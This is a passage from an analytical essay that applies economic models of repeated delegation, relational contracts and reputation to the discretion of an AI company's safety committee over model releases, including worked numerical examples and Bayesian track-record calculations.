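Rewards are just as arbitrary. The committee that gains control happened to receive several models early on that it could clear in time, and was no more scrupulous or skilful than the others. Li and colleagues use this to explain why similar firms can perform differently for decades. Suppose two companies start with identical committees, and ten years later the first company's committee has complete control while the second's can only clear models. The first company earns 1 per release and the second earns 0.8. The second company cannot copy the first's arrangement,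 because its committee has done nothing that the leaders promised to reward with control, and giving it control anyway would show future committees that their choices make no difference.

That last step is my reading of a mechanism that the authors describe more cautiously.

 They say that employees would see a new structure as a breach of a mutual understanding and would punish the firm for it.

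That explanation is less convincing for a restricted committee than for a powerful one. Once the leaders have restricted the committee, they get 0.8 and it gets 0.4. Both would gain from returning to cooperation, or even from giving the committee complete control, so they would agree to forget the past if they could renegotiate. But a committee that expected such a pardon would have less to fear from delaying too often, which would make cooperation harder to sustain. Permanent restriction thus depends on the leaders refusing a deal that would benefit both sides. Permanent control is more stable because the committee already has the most it can get and would refuse any change.

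### Why leaders keep a costly promise

Leaders who have granted complete control get 1 per release, down from the 1.4 they used to get. They still have the formal right to reject the committee's recommendation. But in the model a project needs both sides, and if the leaders broke their word, the committee would stop cooperating. The leaders would then get nothing from this release or any later one. Powell made a similar point to Kellogg Insight, saying that an employee without reliable incentives has no reason to consider the firm's welfare or even to stay.

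The 2014 draft contains a harder test of the promise. There, the default project pays both sides a positive amount *a*, which is more than the principal gets when the agent has his own way. She would therefore rather decide everything herself than leave everything to him. Li and colleagues show that she still honours permanent control if

*b* ≥ (1 − δ)*a*.

If the principal broke her word, she would get *a* once and then nothing, because the agent would leave. At a discount factor of 0.9, she accepts his control unless deciding for herself is worth more than ten times as much to her per period as letting him decide.

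Such loyalty depends on how much damage the agent does by leaving. An AI company can usually release a model without its safety committee's help, at least for a while. If resignations, bad publicity or a regulator's displeasure would do the company little harm, its leaders have no reason to honour a promise to give the committee control, and a committee that understood this would not work in return for such a promise. OpenAI's nonprofit committee is supposed to have a contractual right of approval, which would make the promise easier to believe because going ahead without the committee would do the company more harm.

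### When the leaders can see, or someone can pay

The drift towards extremes requires both hidden information and a lack of payments. In the 2014 draft, Li and colleagues remove these conditions one at a time, and each time a sufficiently patient principal can sustain cooperation for ever on the same terms.

If the leaders could see whether a safe release on time was possible, they would leave the committee's powers alone after every necessary delay and end the relationship after a false one. With the payoffs in the example, the committee would gain 1 from a false delay but lose an average of 1.6 at each later release, a loss worth 14.4 today at a discount factor of 0.9. It would therefore not delay falsely, and the leaders would never have to end the relationship. An honest committee would neither lose nor gain power.

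A safety body that wants to keep its discretion has good reason to let others inspect its search for safeguards. A log of the options it tested, which an outside expert could check, would help it more than a record of how many models it cleared.

Payments work if the principal and the agent can each pay the other. In the draft, the agent pays *B* at the start of each period for his position and gets back a bonus of *B* − *b* if he chooses the principal's favourite. With the numbers above, committee members would pay 2 before each release and receive 1 for clearing it, so they would have no reason to prefer a delay. But a company seems unlikely to sell seats on its safety committee, and the public seems even less likely to accept it.

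Li and colleagues prove that the principal can do just as well without ordinary bonuses, which only she pays. In the example, cooperation and complete control by the agent each create a total of 3 per release, so granting control only moves value from the leaders to the committee, as money would. Restriction creates only 1.2, and promising the committee a higher future value also moves it away from restriction, which paying cash does not. The result depends on the agent's favourite being worth as much in total as the principal's. If delays destroyed a good deal of value, a bonus could cost the leaders less than granting control, unless paying it was costly.

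In the draft, how the relationship can end also depends on whether the agent can choose the default himself once the principal has delegated to him. In the main version he cannot, and the relationship can end in permanent centralization. If he can, the principal prefers to punish him by letting him pick only between the default and her own favourite. The relationship then always ends either with the agent in complete control or with the two parting ways.

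### An opportunity that everyone can see

So far, only the agent has known about the better option. In an extension, Li and colleagues let a new project appear at a random time, and both sides can see it. The project pays the principal more than *B* and the agent no more than *b*. If it had been available from the start, the principal would have adopted it immediately.

At an AI company, such a project might be an automated test that clears most models on time and leaves the committee with little to do. Suppose the test is worth 2.05 per release to the leaders and 0.8 to the committee. A company without a committee history would adopt it. If the leaders have already promised the committee 1.9, using the test for every release would break that promise, and if they have promised 2, they cannot use it even once.

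Li and colleagues prove that the principal may delay adopting the project if it is not too profitable and was unlikely enough to appear. They also prove that she may never adopt it if it was unlikely enough to appear and the two sides are impatient enough. Her refusal rewards the agent for decisions made in her favour before the project existed, so it looks foolish to anyone who sees only the present choice.

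The result matters for judging safety bodies from outside. When a company passes up an obvious improvement because a committee objects, its leaders may be weak, the committee may be obstructive, or the company may be keeping an old promise. An observer cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

### Sears, Apple and General Motors

Kellogg Insight illustrates the theory with the Sears catalog. By the early 1990s, the American retailer was losing a lot of money on its mail-order business, and analysts had urged it for years to invest in its shops instead. The catalog had once brought in a huge part of the company's revenue, and its managers had gained more power each year until the leadership could not overrule them.

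The 2014 draft uses the example of Apple's engineers, taken from the management scholar Donald Sull. They had created the Apple II, the Macintosh and the PowerBook with a great deal of freedom from the company. When computers became a commodity in the 1990s, Apple needed to cut costs and work faster, but the engineers refused to change their ways. Li and colleagues also mention General Motors, where car designers worked independently of the engineers even though analysts had long praised Toyota for designing cars that were easy to manufacture.

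These stories fit the model but don't test it. Nobody has shown that Sears or Apple promised future control in return for past restraint, and a division that earns most of the money may be powerful without any promise. Apple's story in particular can be read in more than one way, since Orzach and Quist use its designers to argue that a boss's interference can motivate people. The endings also fit poorly, because permanent control survives any loss in the model but lasted in these companies only until the losses became unbearable. Sears eventually closed its catalog business, and General Motors made its designers report to engineering after losing $4.5 billion in 1991 and $23.5 billion in 1992.

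When they wrote the draft, Li and colleagues knew of no study that followed how the division of control inside firms changes over time.

### How well a safety committee fits

The model assumes that the same agent stays throughout. Altman left OpenAI's committee in its first year, and Christiano joined it in 2026. A member who expects to serve for two years gains little from control that might arrive after 15 releases, and a new member inherits a standing that somebody else earned or lost. The committee can still behave like a single lasting agent if its members care about its influence after they leave, as people who join to reduce a danger may well do. If they don't care, the committee is closer to Alonso and Matouschek's short-lived agents, who cannot earn discretion.

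The assumption about pay fits safety committees better than it first seems to, even though members may receive fees or hold shares. Ordinary payments from the company would not stop the drift, and nobody proposes to charge members for asking for a delay.

A greater difficulty is that OpenAI's committee dates only from 2024. In the example, which uses a discount factor of 0.9, more than ten releases usually pass before either side reaches a permanent regime. Even if OpenAI's leaders were following the model exactly, the committee's powers would probably still be in the range where they rise and fall, so an observer could not yet tell a lasting gain from a temporary one.

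Outside events can also change what the committee has been promised. In the model, only the committee's choices and the lottery can change its promised value. At OpenAI, the conditions the attorneys general set in 2025 or the 2026 rewrite of the safety framework could have cancelled a promise or fulfilled one early. Leaders who expect more such events should rely less on rewards that are ten releases away.

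Finally, the model keeps *p* constant, so a safe release on time is as likely for the tenth AI model as for the first. But more capable AI models may be harder to make safe by a given date. Suppose the share that a committee can clear on time falls from 40% to 20%, and the leaders do not notice and keep their accounts as before. Because the AI models had become more dangerous, a committee that starts at 1.6 and continues to report honestly would then have less than a 5% chance of avoiding permanent restriction.

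## Models in which discretion shrinks, fluctuates or is conceded at once

In the model of Li and colleagues, a lucky committee gains permanent control, and the leaders accept this because they would lose more if the committee stopped cooperating. If the leaders would rather have no committee than one that always gets its way, they won't keep a promise of permanent control, and the committee's discretion shrinks over time. Under other assumptions, an agent's discretion rises and falls forever, or he receives all of it on the first day.

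### An account that runs down

In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) studied an agent who wants to adopt every project and a principal who wants to adopt only the good ones. Each period, the principal publicly chooses whether to delegate or freeze. If she freezes, nothing happens and both get zero. If she delegates, the agent sees whether the project is good or bad and decides whether to adopt it. The principal never learns which kind it was.

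For a safety committee, the project can be delaying the release of a new model. In a made-up example, 30% of new models need a delay. A necessary delay is worth 3 to the committee and 1 to the leaders. A needless delay is still worth 1 to the committee but gives the leaders −1. The discount factor is 0.9. The leaders would average 0.3 per release if the committee delayed only when necessary, 0 if they ignored the committee, and −0.4 if it delayed every model.

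Lipnowski and Ramos prove that a "Dynamic Capital Budget" with two regimes can achieve the best results available to the two sides. In the example, the committee starts with an account measured in delays. Each delay deducts 1 from the account, and the remainder grows by a ninth before the next release to compensate the committee for waiting. The committee asks for a necessary delay because it gains 3 from it. It has no reason to ask for a needless one, because it gains only 1 now, which the deduction offsets.

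The leaders do best when the account starts with about two delays. The ledger below is for a committee that asks only for necessary delays.

| Release | Balance before | Committee's decision | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | On time | 2.22 |
| 2 | 2.22 | On time | 2.47 |
| 3 | 2.47 | Delay | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.63 | On time | 1.81 |
| 5 | 1.81 | Delay | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.90 | Delay | Overdrawn |

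The second regime begins after the sixth release and never ends. The committee can still ask for a delay, but after each delay the leaders release the next two models on schedule, whatever the committee tells them. The committee loses about 1.02 in today's terms by having no say over two releases, slightly more than the 1 it would gain from a needless delay. If it had no say over just one release, it would lose only 0.64, too little to deter it from asking for a needless delay.

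The committee therefore never asks for a needless delay in the second regime, but the leaders skip some necessary ones. On average, the committee has a say in five releases out of eight. In the other three, the leaders release a model knowing there is a 30% chance that it needed more work. An earlier version of the article (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018) describes a similar change in maturing organisations, which earn less revenue but a higher yield.

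### Why the account has a ceiling

If the committee in the example allowed ten on-time model releases in a row, its balance would rise from 2 to 5.74. One more would bring it to 6.37, but the leaders cannot credibly promise that much. Their expected gain from the rest of the relationship is zero when the balance is just under 6, and above that they would do better to ignore the committee for good.

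When the account is nearly full, the leaders let the committee delay the next model whether or not it needs more work. This rewards the committee for its earlier restraint. The leaders have to give the reward now because the committee would not believe a promise to give it later.

The ceiling is also why the committee eventually loses its freedom. However well it has behaved, it can never save up more than about six delays, and at some point enough models will need extra work to use them all. The leaders face no similar limit at the bottom, because they can keep the second regime going forever at a profit of 0.2 per release.

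The committee's opening balance makes an early loss more likely. With these numbers, interest covers the average deduction for necessary delays only if the balance is at least 3. A larger opening balance would last longer, but the leaders would have to allow more needless delays later.

The results differ because leaders in Li and colleagues' example still gain from a committee in full control, whereas here they would get −0.4 from one and zero by ignoring it. A safety body can therefore hope to keep wide powers only if the company would be better off always following its decisions than ignoring them.

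Arthur Campbell's *Political Capital* is even harsher, as Rantakari (2016) summarises it in *Relational Influence*. The agent cannot save up capital; he uses it up by recommending projects and never gets any back.

### Budgets with a binding promise

The ceiling disappears if the leaders can bind themselves. In the example, a committee with a balance of 10 could then delay every model forever, because each delay would leave it with 9 and interest would bring it back to 10. The leaders would have to accept a loss of 0.4 on every release.

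Guo and Hörner study a principal with this kind of commitment. She decides in each period whether to supply a good that the agent always wants, and she can never check how much he needs it. A high need today can also make a high need tomorrow more likely. This persistence is realistic for AI, since a flaw in one model may well turn up in its successor.

In *Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020), the best mechanism gives the agent a "quantified entitlement", the number of units he may claim in a row. A committee with an entitlement of three could delay the next three models without giving a reason. The drift to one extreme or the other occurs even when the principal can bind herself. Her commitment only makes the extreme that favours the agent possible even when she would be better off without him.

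A principal who can check an agent's claims has less need to cut his later discretion each time he makes one. Malenko (2019) analysed a division manager who always wants to invest more and who alone sees which projects arrive. Headquarters can audit a project at a cost. Under certain conditions, its best policy is to give the manager a spending account, refill it over time and set a threshold for project size. The manager pays for projects below the threshold from the account, and headquarters audits larger ones and then pays for them in full.

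Under an equivalent rule, a safety committee would have an allowance of short delays that it need not justify, and an outside expert would check any request for a long one. A long delay that passed the check would not use up any of the allowance. In the first example, three necessary delays permanently reduced the committee's powers. Under a rule like Malenko's, they would have done so only if they were too short to be worth checking.

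Malenko also finds that the size of the account can depend on how the manager's past projects performed, if headquarters can see their results.

### Learning only from what goes ahead

In Rantakari's model, the principal learns what a project was worth only if she carries it out.

The agent again wants every project carried out. He knows whether each project is strong or mediocre and tells the principal, truthfully or not. They both then see what the project would cost, and she decides whether to carry it out.

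For example, suppose a safety team proposes a safeguard for each new model, and the company finds out how well it works only by installing it. A strong safeguard is worth 0.8 and a mediocre one 0.2, and 35% are strong. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the company trusts the team, it installs a safeguard whenever the value is higher than the cost, so it installs 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the mediocre ones. The team gets the value of whatever the company installs and bears none of the cost.

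By calling a mediocre safeguard strong, the team raises the chance of installation from 20% to 80% and gains 0.12 on average. If the company installs the safeguard, it discovers the exaggeration and stops listening, which lowers the team's average payoff from 0.25 to 0.17 per model. With these numbers, the team tells the truth if its discount factor is at least about 0.65, and its influence never has to change.

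If the team is less patient, the company has to make honesty more attractive. It can install some mediocre safeguards at a loss, so that the team gains less by exaggerating. Rantakari calls this "corporate socialism", because the company treats good and bad proposals more alike than their value justifies. The company may also favour strong safeguards, which makes its trust more valuable to the team. However, this also increases the gain from calling a mediocre safeguard strong, so with an impatient team the company instead rejects some strong safeguards that are worth their cost.

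The company can do better still by adjusting the team's influence according to what the team proposes. A team that admits its safeguard is mediocre gains influence over later decisions. The company loses less this way than by installing the mediocre safeguard now, because it can spread the reward over several models and the team may have a strong safeguard to propose by the time it uses that influence. In Rantakari's own example, a department that admits its favourite job candidate is mediocre gets priority in the next year's hiring.

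A team that calls its safeguard strong loses influence if the company then rejects it as too expensive. The company never tests a safeguard that it rejects, so without this penalty the team would lose nothing by exaggerating whenever the safeguard turned out to be too expensive. In equilibrium the team never exaggerates, so the company knows it is penalising an honest team and reduces the team's influence only a little.

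In the 2016 paper, the team's influence stays the same if the company installs a strong safeguard. In Rantakari's 2022 abstract, acceptance instead increases an agent's influence if it is low and reduces it if it is already high.

No arrangement is permanent. A small departure from the company's preferred rule barely lowers its payoff, but each further step lowers it by more than the one before. The company therefore prefers many small changes in the team's influence to one large one, and a team with unusually high or low influence tends to move back towards the middle. In the models of Lipnowski and Ramos and of Li and colleagues, the principal can only choose whether to follow a recommendation. Rantakari's principal can also choose how expensive a project she will accept, and this finer control keeps influence away from the extremes.

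The evidence for this last result is weaker than for the others. Rantakari could not solve for the best arrangement and calls the discussion of its dynamics mainly descriptive. The numerical illustration allows only three levels of influence, and in it a moderately impatient agent spends much of the time at the highest level, while a more impatient one spends more time at the lowest. The model also assumes that the principal observes the results of accepted projects perfectly. If she didn't, she would probably have to compare long runs of recommendations with what an honest agent would have sent, and perhaps overlook small exaggerations.

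### A review halfway through

In *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (Liu, 2026), the principal learns from a review that she receives regardless of what the agent recommends. The agent knows the quality of his project and always wants more funding, while the principal wants to match the funding to the quality. She funds the project for two periods and receives a good or bad public review in between, with a good one more likely for a better project. She commits in advance to how the funding will depend on the agent's claim and on the review.

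Liu solves the case in which quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the chance of a good review equals the quality. Funding then depends on the agent's claim as follows.

| Quality claimed | First period | After a good review | After a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

An agent who claims more gets more discretion at first and less later, whichever way the review goes. Only an agent who expects a good review will accept those terms. Without the agent's claims, the principal would give everyone 0.5 at first and then either 0.67 or 0.33, depending on the review. Using the claims reduces her total loss only from about 0.139 to 0.133, so in this case nearly all the benefit comes from the review.

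If the funding stands for discretion, a company could offer a new safety body a choice between modest powers with lenient terms and wide powers that the body would lose after a bad outside review. The company would learn something from the choice about how good the body thought its own judgment was. But Liu's model has only one review, and quality never changes. A committee whose members and models change every year would need new reviews, and the company might not stick to the terms after the first review.

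In *The dynamics of project standards* (McClellan, 2025), a principal watches a project's profitability and commits to shutting the project down if profitability falls below a standard. The agent reports at the start how fast he expects profitability to grow. If he reports low growth, the standard stays fixed. If he reports high growth, the standard may rise without limit, fall towards the level that is best for the principal, or be the same as for low growth. Leaders who become stricter with a committee every year may therefore be applying terms they set at the beginning rather than reacting to a disappointing record.

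### Holding out

In the models discussed so far, the agent's own decisions, claims or results affect how much discretion he has. In *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, Wenhao Li (2023) describes an agent who gets complete discretion without having done anything.

The principal and the agent have to agree on a single project. In each round, the principal says which projects she would allow. The agent, who alone knows which projects are feasible, picks one of the allowed projects or stays silent. If he stays silent, there is another round. The principal can't commit to what she will allow in later rounds.

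Suppose a new model can be released under a quick plan or a long one, and only the committee knows which plans are workable. The leaders value the quick plan at 0.8 and the long one at 0.3. The committee values them at 0.6 and 0.8. The probability is 60% that both plans are workable, 30% that only the long one is, and 10% that only the quick one is. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9.

Leaders who could commit in advance would allow only the quick plan for three rounds and then allow either plan. A committee with both plans available would take the quick one, because a payoff of 0.6 now is better than 0.8 three rounds later, which is worth 0.58 now. The leaders could expect a payoff of about 0.63.

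This strategy fails if the leaders can't commit to it. If the committee stays silent in the first round, the leaders conclude that the quick plan isn't workable and allow the long one in the second. The committee knows this, and a payoff of 0.8 one round later is worth 0.72 to it, so it stays silent even when the quick plan is workable. The leaders then end up with the long plan one round late. They do better by allowing everything at the start, which gives them 0.35.

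They might instead try to refuse for longer. But the longer the committee stays silent, the more certain they become that it has no quick plan or will never reveal one, and eventually refusing is no longer worth the wait. Wenhao Li proves that immediate and complete discretion is the only equilibrium outcome if the agent is patient enough. In the example, the agent's discount factor has to be above 0.75, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.8. The result doesn't depend on the principal's patience or on how far the principal's and agent's preferences differ.

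The committee has not earned this discretion, but from outside the discretion looks the same as the trust a good committee might have built over years.

The result depends on who speaks first. Mallick and Teoman (2022), in *The Art of Waiting*, let the agent propose projects and the principal accept or reject them. Under some conditions, the principal can then do as well without commitment as with it. They suggest that organisations may gain by letting employees propose projects freely instead of restricting them to a list.

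If there is just one round and the principal has no commitment, the agent proposes only his favourite project and she accepts it, according to *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023). She regains some power if she can credibly threaten to choose nothing. For the leaders of an AI company, that would mean shelving a finished model, and few committees would believe they would do it.

Wenhao Li's game also ends with the first agreement, so the principal has no later projects for which a reputation for firmness would help. Leaders who expect many more releases might refuse a long plan now, even at a loss, to make the committee more forthcoming next time. The same concern for future projects that lets leaders keep a promise of discretion would here help them withhold it.

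### Which assumptions a release committee meets

In every model in the table, the agent knows something about the projects that the principal doesn't, and he isn't paid for good decisions. The models differ in what the principal sees and what she can promise.

| Model | What the principal sees | What she can commit to | How the agent's discretion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | His recommendations | Nothing, but she needs his cooperation | Rises and falls, then becomes permanently wide or narrow |
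| Lipnowski and Ramos | Whether he adopts a project | Nothing, and she can do without him | Wide at first, then permanently narrower |
| Guo and Hörner | His claims | All future decisions | Moves to one extreme or the other |
| Malenko | Whatever she pays to audit | Rules for the account and audits | Shrinks as he spends and recovers as she refills the account |
| Rantakari | The value of projects that go ahead | Nothing | Fluctuates without end |
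| Liu | One public review | Funding in both periods | Rises after a good review, falls after a bad one |
| McClellan | Profitability while the project runs | The standard for shutting down | Stays fixed, narrows or widens, depending on his first report |
| Wenhao Li | Whether he picks a project or stays silent | Only what she allows in this round | Complete from the start |

The most important factor is probably whether a company can do without its committee. If leaders can release a model over the committee's objections and lose little by it, they are in the position that Lipnowski and Ramos describe, and the committee should expect its freedom to shrink. A contractual right of approval, such as OpenAI's nonprofit committee is supposed to have, would protect that freedom.

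Such a right also lets a committee hold out. A committee that doesn't mind waiting has even less reason to accept a quick plan than the agent in Wenhao Li's model, who loses something with every round of silence. Its discretion would then come from its veto and would not be evidence of good judgment. The conditions that the attorneys general set in 2025 also make holding out easier, because the company cannot withdraw a promise to a third party as easily as one to its own committee.

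The length of a delay is usually negotiable, so Rantakari's model fits better than those in which the leaders can only agree or refuse. A committee that asks for four weeks and gets two has lost a little influence over that release but has not moved into a new regime. Gradual changes in both directions are therefore more plausible than a sudden, permanent one.

What the leaders learn afterwards depends on what the committee may propose. If it proposes releases, each one the leaders approve tests its judgment, because the model goes into use and people can see how it behaves. The committee can build influence by being right in public. If it also proposes safeguards, the company can measure at least some of their effects.

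A committee that can only ask for delays is instead tested when the leaders refuse, because the model is then released on schedule and any serious fault may show. When they agree, nobody sees what would have happened without the delay, although the extra work may reveal a fault. Rantakari's reasoning implies that an agent should lose influence for making claims that nobody can test, so this committee would lose influence when the leaders grant its requests.

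The committee therefore builds up its balance when it keeps quiet and draws it down when it does its job of delaying dangerous models. Its balance is lowest after several dangerous models in a row, when the next one may well be dangerous too. If the share of models that need a delay rose from 30% to 50% in the first example, the committee would need a balance of 5 instead of 3 for the interest to cover its average spending. A balance of 5 is close to the most that the leaders could credibly promise.

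The closest match in the literature to such a committee is a firm that wants to reject more job applicants than a regulator would like. Martellini and Menzio (2023) worked out how to regulate the firm's hiring when only the firm can see how well an applicant would fit. If the firm's promised value falls too low, it may permanently lose the decision and have to hire every applicant. For a safety committee, the equivalent would be having every later model released on schedule.

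## What a track record can show about a safety body

In Li and colleagues' model, honest committees lose power even though their leaders know exactly what the committees are like. Real leaders seldom know this, so a committee can also earn discretion by giving them evidence about its judgment and bias. How quickly it can do so depends on how much each release reveals.

### Clean releases and checkable forecasts

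Bayes' rule describes how beliefs should change with evidence. Suppose the leaders think a safety body is equally likely to be good or poor, which makes the odds 1 to 1. After each release, they should multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the body is good) / (probability of the result if it is poor).

Suppose also that a good body lets a serious incident through in 1% of releases and a poor one in 5%. These rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured the real ones. A clean release is then 99% likely with a good body and 95% likely with a poor one, so it multiplies the odds that the body is good by only 1.04. Ten clean releases multiply the odds by 1.5, which raises the leaders' confidence that the body is good from 50% to 60%. Raising it to 95% requires multiplying the odds by about 20. That takes about 73 clean releases in a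 row, which fewer than half of all good bodies would achieve. One incident divides the odds by five, which cancels out 39 clean releases.

Checkable forecasts provide evidence faster than release outcomes do. Suppose the body predicts before each release, for instance, whether outside testers will get around a certain safeguard within a month, and that a good body is right 80% of the time and a poor one 60%. A right forecast multiplies the odds that the body is good by 80/60, or 1.33, and a wrong one multiplies them by 20/40, or 0.5. A good body makes four right forecasts for every wrong one, so each forecast multiplies the odds by about 1.1 on average, and about 33 forecasts multiply them by 20. Release outcomes take about 121 releases to do the same, allowing for the occasional incident that even a good body lets through.

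| Record | Odds multiplied by | Confidence that the body is good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean releases | 1.5 | 60% |
| 9 clean releases and one incident | 0.29 | 22% |
| 73 clean releases | 20 | 95% |
| 28 of 35 forecasts right | 25 | 96% |
| 23 of 33 forecasts right | 0.73 | 42% |

In the last row, about one good body in nine would, through bad luck, get 23 or fewer of its 33 forecasts right, and its leaders would then trust it less than they did at the start.

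These figures treat the forecasts as independent, which they might not be. If a body makes 11 forecasts about one model and they all rest on the same assumption, they are right or wrong together and count as only one forecast. The results for releases also depend heavily on the assumed rates. If both rates were a tenth as high, reaching a factor of 20 would take about 750 clean releases.

Leaders may be able to defer to a safety body before they are 95% sure that it is good. If the harm from deferring to a poor body would be three times the benefit of deferring to a good one, they should defer once they are 75% sure. Starting from even odds, they would reach that level after 27 clean releases or an average of 12 forecasts.

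The committee's bias is also hard to learn. Suppose the leaders can estimate after each release how many days of extra work they should have wanted, but the estimate is typically off by 20 days. If the committee always asks for ten days too many, the leaders would need about 16 releases to be fairly sure it is biased. Once they know the bias, they can correct for it by capping the delay. But a delay tends to destroy the evidence they would need to make these estimates.

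### Delays that nobody can check

If a body approves a release and the model causes serious harm, everyone can see the mistake. But nobody sees what a blocked model would have done, so a needless block looks the same as a wise one. For this reason, the two delays that Kolter says OpenAI's committee has requested are weak evidence about its judgment.

Clean releases can also make a committee look more skilled than it is. A committee that demanded two months of extra safety work on every model would probably have few incidents, even if it couldn't tell which models needed it.

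A good reputation can make it harder to learn whether a safety body's warnings are right. In *Reputation without a Control Group*, Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026) study an adviser who warns that a project is harder than it looks. Successive engineers then choose between a standard method, which fails exactly when the warning is right, and an expensive method that always works. A failure with the standard method therefore improves the adviser's reputation. But an engineer who trusts the adviser enough chooses the expensive method, the project succeeds, and nobody learns whether the warning was right.

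The adviser can also deliberately let engineers' skill with the standard method lapse. Engineers learn the method by taking part when their predecessors use it, and without that experience it costs them more to use. In Lashkery and Lukyanov's equilibrium, the adviser lets an engineer test one warning. If the warning proves right, he does not recommend the next project, so the incoming engineer never sees the standard method in use. When he starts recommending projects again, she chooses the expensive method, although his reputation has not changed since the pause began. If she would have had the skill anyway, he would not have paused. The paper proves only that this can happen, using a numerical example. An AI company that always added every safeguard its committee asked for might similarly lose the staff and tests needed to find out which safeguards were necessary.

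In this model, occasional outside assessments eventually expose a poor adviser, but this can take a long time. Suppose an assessor checks one warning in ten and always finds out whether it was right. With the forecasting figures above, a good body would need to issue about 330 warnings, on average, to shift the odds in its favor by a factor of 20.

### Old successes and new models

Bayes' rule as used so far assumes that a good body stays good. But its members change, and AI models change between releases. A committee that judged chatbots well may be poor at judging agents that act on their own for days.

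Suppose there is a 5% chance before each release that the body's competence no longer applies, in which case the body is again equally likely to be good or poor. With the incident rates above, the leaders' confidence that the body is good can never exceed about 68%, however many clean releases they see, because old evidence loses its value as fast as new evidence arrives. Forecasts help because a body can make many of them about each model.

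It may be useful for reputations to fade. In *Lecture 10*, notes for an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a competent firm can choose to make an effort and an inept one cannot. If firms never change type, a competent firm with a long good record could stop trying without customers noticing for a while. Customers foresee this, so a good record loses its value and, in the simplest kind of equilibrium, the firm never makes an effort. If new firms sometimes replace old ones without customers knowing, a competent firm always has a reason to show that it is competent, and it can keep up its effort if the cost is low enough.

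Wolitzky also covers work by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn on how the kind of news customers receive affects whether firms invest in quality. If customers learn only from breakdowns, firms with a good reputation keep investing to protect it, while those with a bad one stop. If customers learn only from breakthroughs, firms invest when their reputation is low and stop when it is high. A safety body that leaders judge only by its incidents resembles a firm whose customers learn only from breakdowns, so after one bad incident it may see little point in improving. If leaders also judged it by its forecasts, it would have a way to rebuild its reputation.

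### Clearing a dangerous model to look reasonable

So far we have assumed that the body gives its honest opinion. If it cares about its reputation, it may instead give the advice that makes it look good. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that this can make the advice worthless.

In their example, each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the car mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs he made but not whether they were right.

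Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth -2, and 1% of mechanics are bad. A good mechanic replaces half of the engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement in a row doubles the odds that a mechanic is bad. After eight in a row, the odds are more than 2 to 1 and no customer will hire him. A good mechanic who has replaced seven in a row will therefore do a tune-up even if the next car needs a new engine, because a tune-up proves that he is not bad. The customer foresees this and stays away. This means the seventh replacement would already end his business, so he would avoid that one too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first customer.

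With these payoffs, nobody ever hires the mechanic if his discount factor is above 0.75 and customers always return to a mechanic who has proved he is good. If customers do not always return, he may get some work, but Wolitzky shows that his average payoff falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

A safety committee is in the mechanic's position if its leaders suspect that it would delay every model, safe or not. A good committee that has asked to delay several dangerous models in a row may clear the next dangerous one to show that it is reasonable. Leaders who expect this have no reason to listen to the committee.

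*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) worked out when this happens. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the adviser could do to attract them must risk making him look bad. Letting later customers see whether the car worked does not solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. Forgetting old decisions may not solve it either. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a dissertation on the mechanic game, found that the behaviour persists when customers see only recent repairs, as long as they see enough of them.

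It does help if enough mechanics make the right repair regardless of how it affects their reputation. In the example, customers would always hire a mechanic if they thought there was more than a one in three chance he was like this. A company could try to appoint such people to its safety committee, but this would help only if its leaders believed it had succeeded. Giving the committee a contractual right of approval might also help, because a committee that leaders can't ignore has less to fear from looking obstructive.

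Ely and Välimäki also found that the loss is avoidable when all parties have long-run objectives. Each customer in the example needs only one repair and won't risk a bad one to inform later customers. Leaders who expect many more releases might accept a suspicious run of delays to learn more about their committee.

### Raising weak alarms to prove competence

However, a lasting relationship is not always enough. In *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) study a principal and an agent who both care about the future. The agent wants the principal to keep using him, and only a success can prove that he is competent.

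Suppose an outside evaluator wants continued access to a company's models. A good evaluator finds a real flaw in 20% of models and a hint of one in another 40%, and 10% of these hints turn out to be real flaws. A poor evaluator finds nothing. Either evaluator can raise an alarm, which the company then investigates. The company's payoff is 1 from a confirmed alarm and -1 from a false one, and giving access reduces its payoff by 0.05 per model. Its discount factor is 0.8.

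If the company were certain that the evaluator was good, it would gain 0.15 per model, because the evaluator would not need to prove itself and could raise only well-founded alarms. But if it were only 99.9% certain, it would never give access.

The reason is that an evaluator on its last chance, which will lose access unless it finds something, has a strong incentive to raise an alarm on a mere hint. Even with a good evaluator, the company then has a 24% chance of a confirmed alarm, worth 1.6 including the later benefits, and a 36% chance of a false one. After the cost of access, it expects to lose 0.026. It therefore never offers a last chance, and Deb and colleagues prove that without one the relationship cannot start. Like the strict version of the mechanic example, their result assumes that the principal doesn't drop an agent who has just proved himself.

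Bonuses do not help. Paying for confirmed alarms would only encourage more weak ones. The company could promise to pay for honest silence, but it would have no reason to keep that promise when it was about to end the relationship.

It does help to agree that the relationship may end even if the agent proves himself. If the company gives access for three models and then ends it whatever happens, the evaluator gains nothing by raising a weak alarm. Deb and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that term limits can improve politicians' decisions. But an evaluator whose future doesn't depend on its record can't earn more discretion. A less drastic option is to guarantee access for several models and then decide whether to renew it. The evaluator can then wait for a real flaw, although its incentive to impress the company returns towards the end of the term.

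### When trust makes failure more revealing

The leaders' trust can also affect how much they learn from an outcome. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), the effort people put into carrying out an expert's advice depends on his reputation. If a company follows a safety body's release plan half-heartedly and something goes wrong, its leaders can't tell whether the plan or the execution was at fault. They are more likely to blame the plan if they trusted the body and followed the plan carefully.

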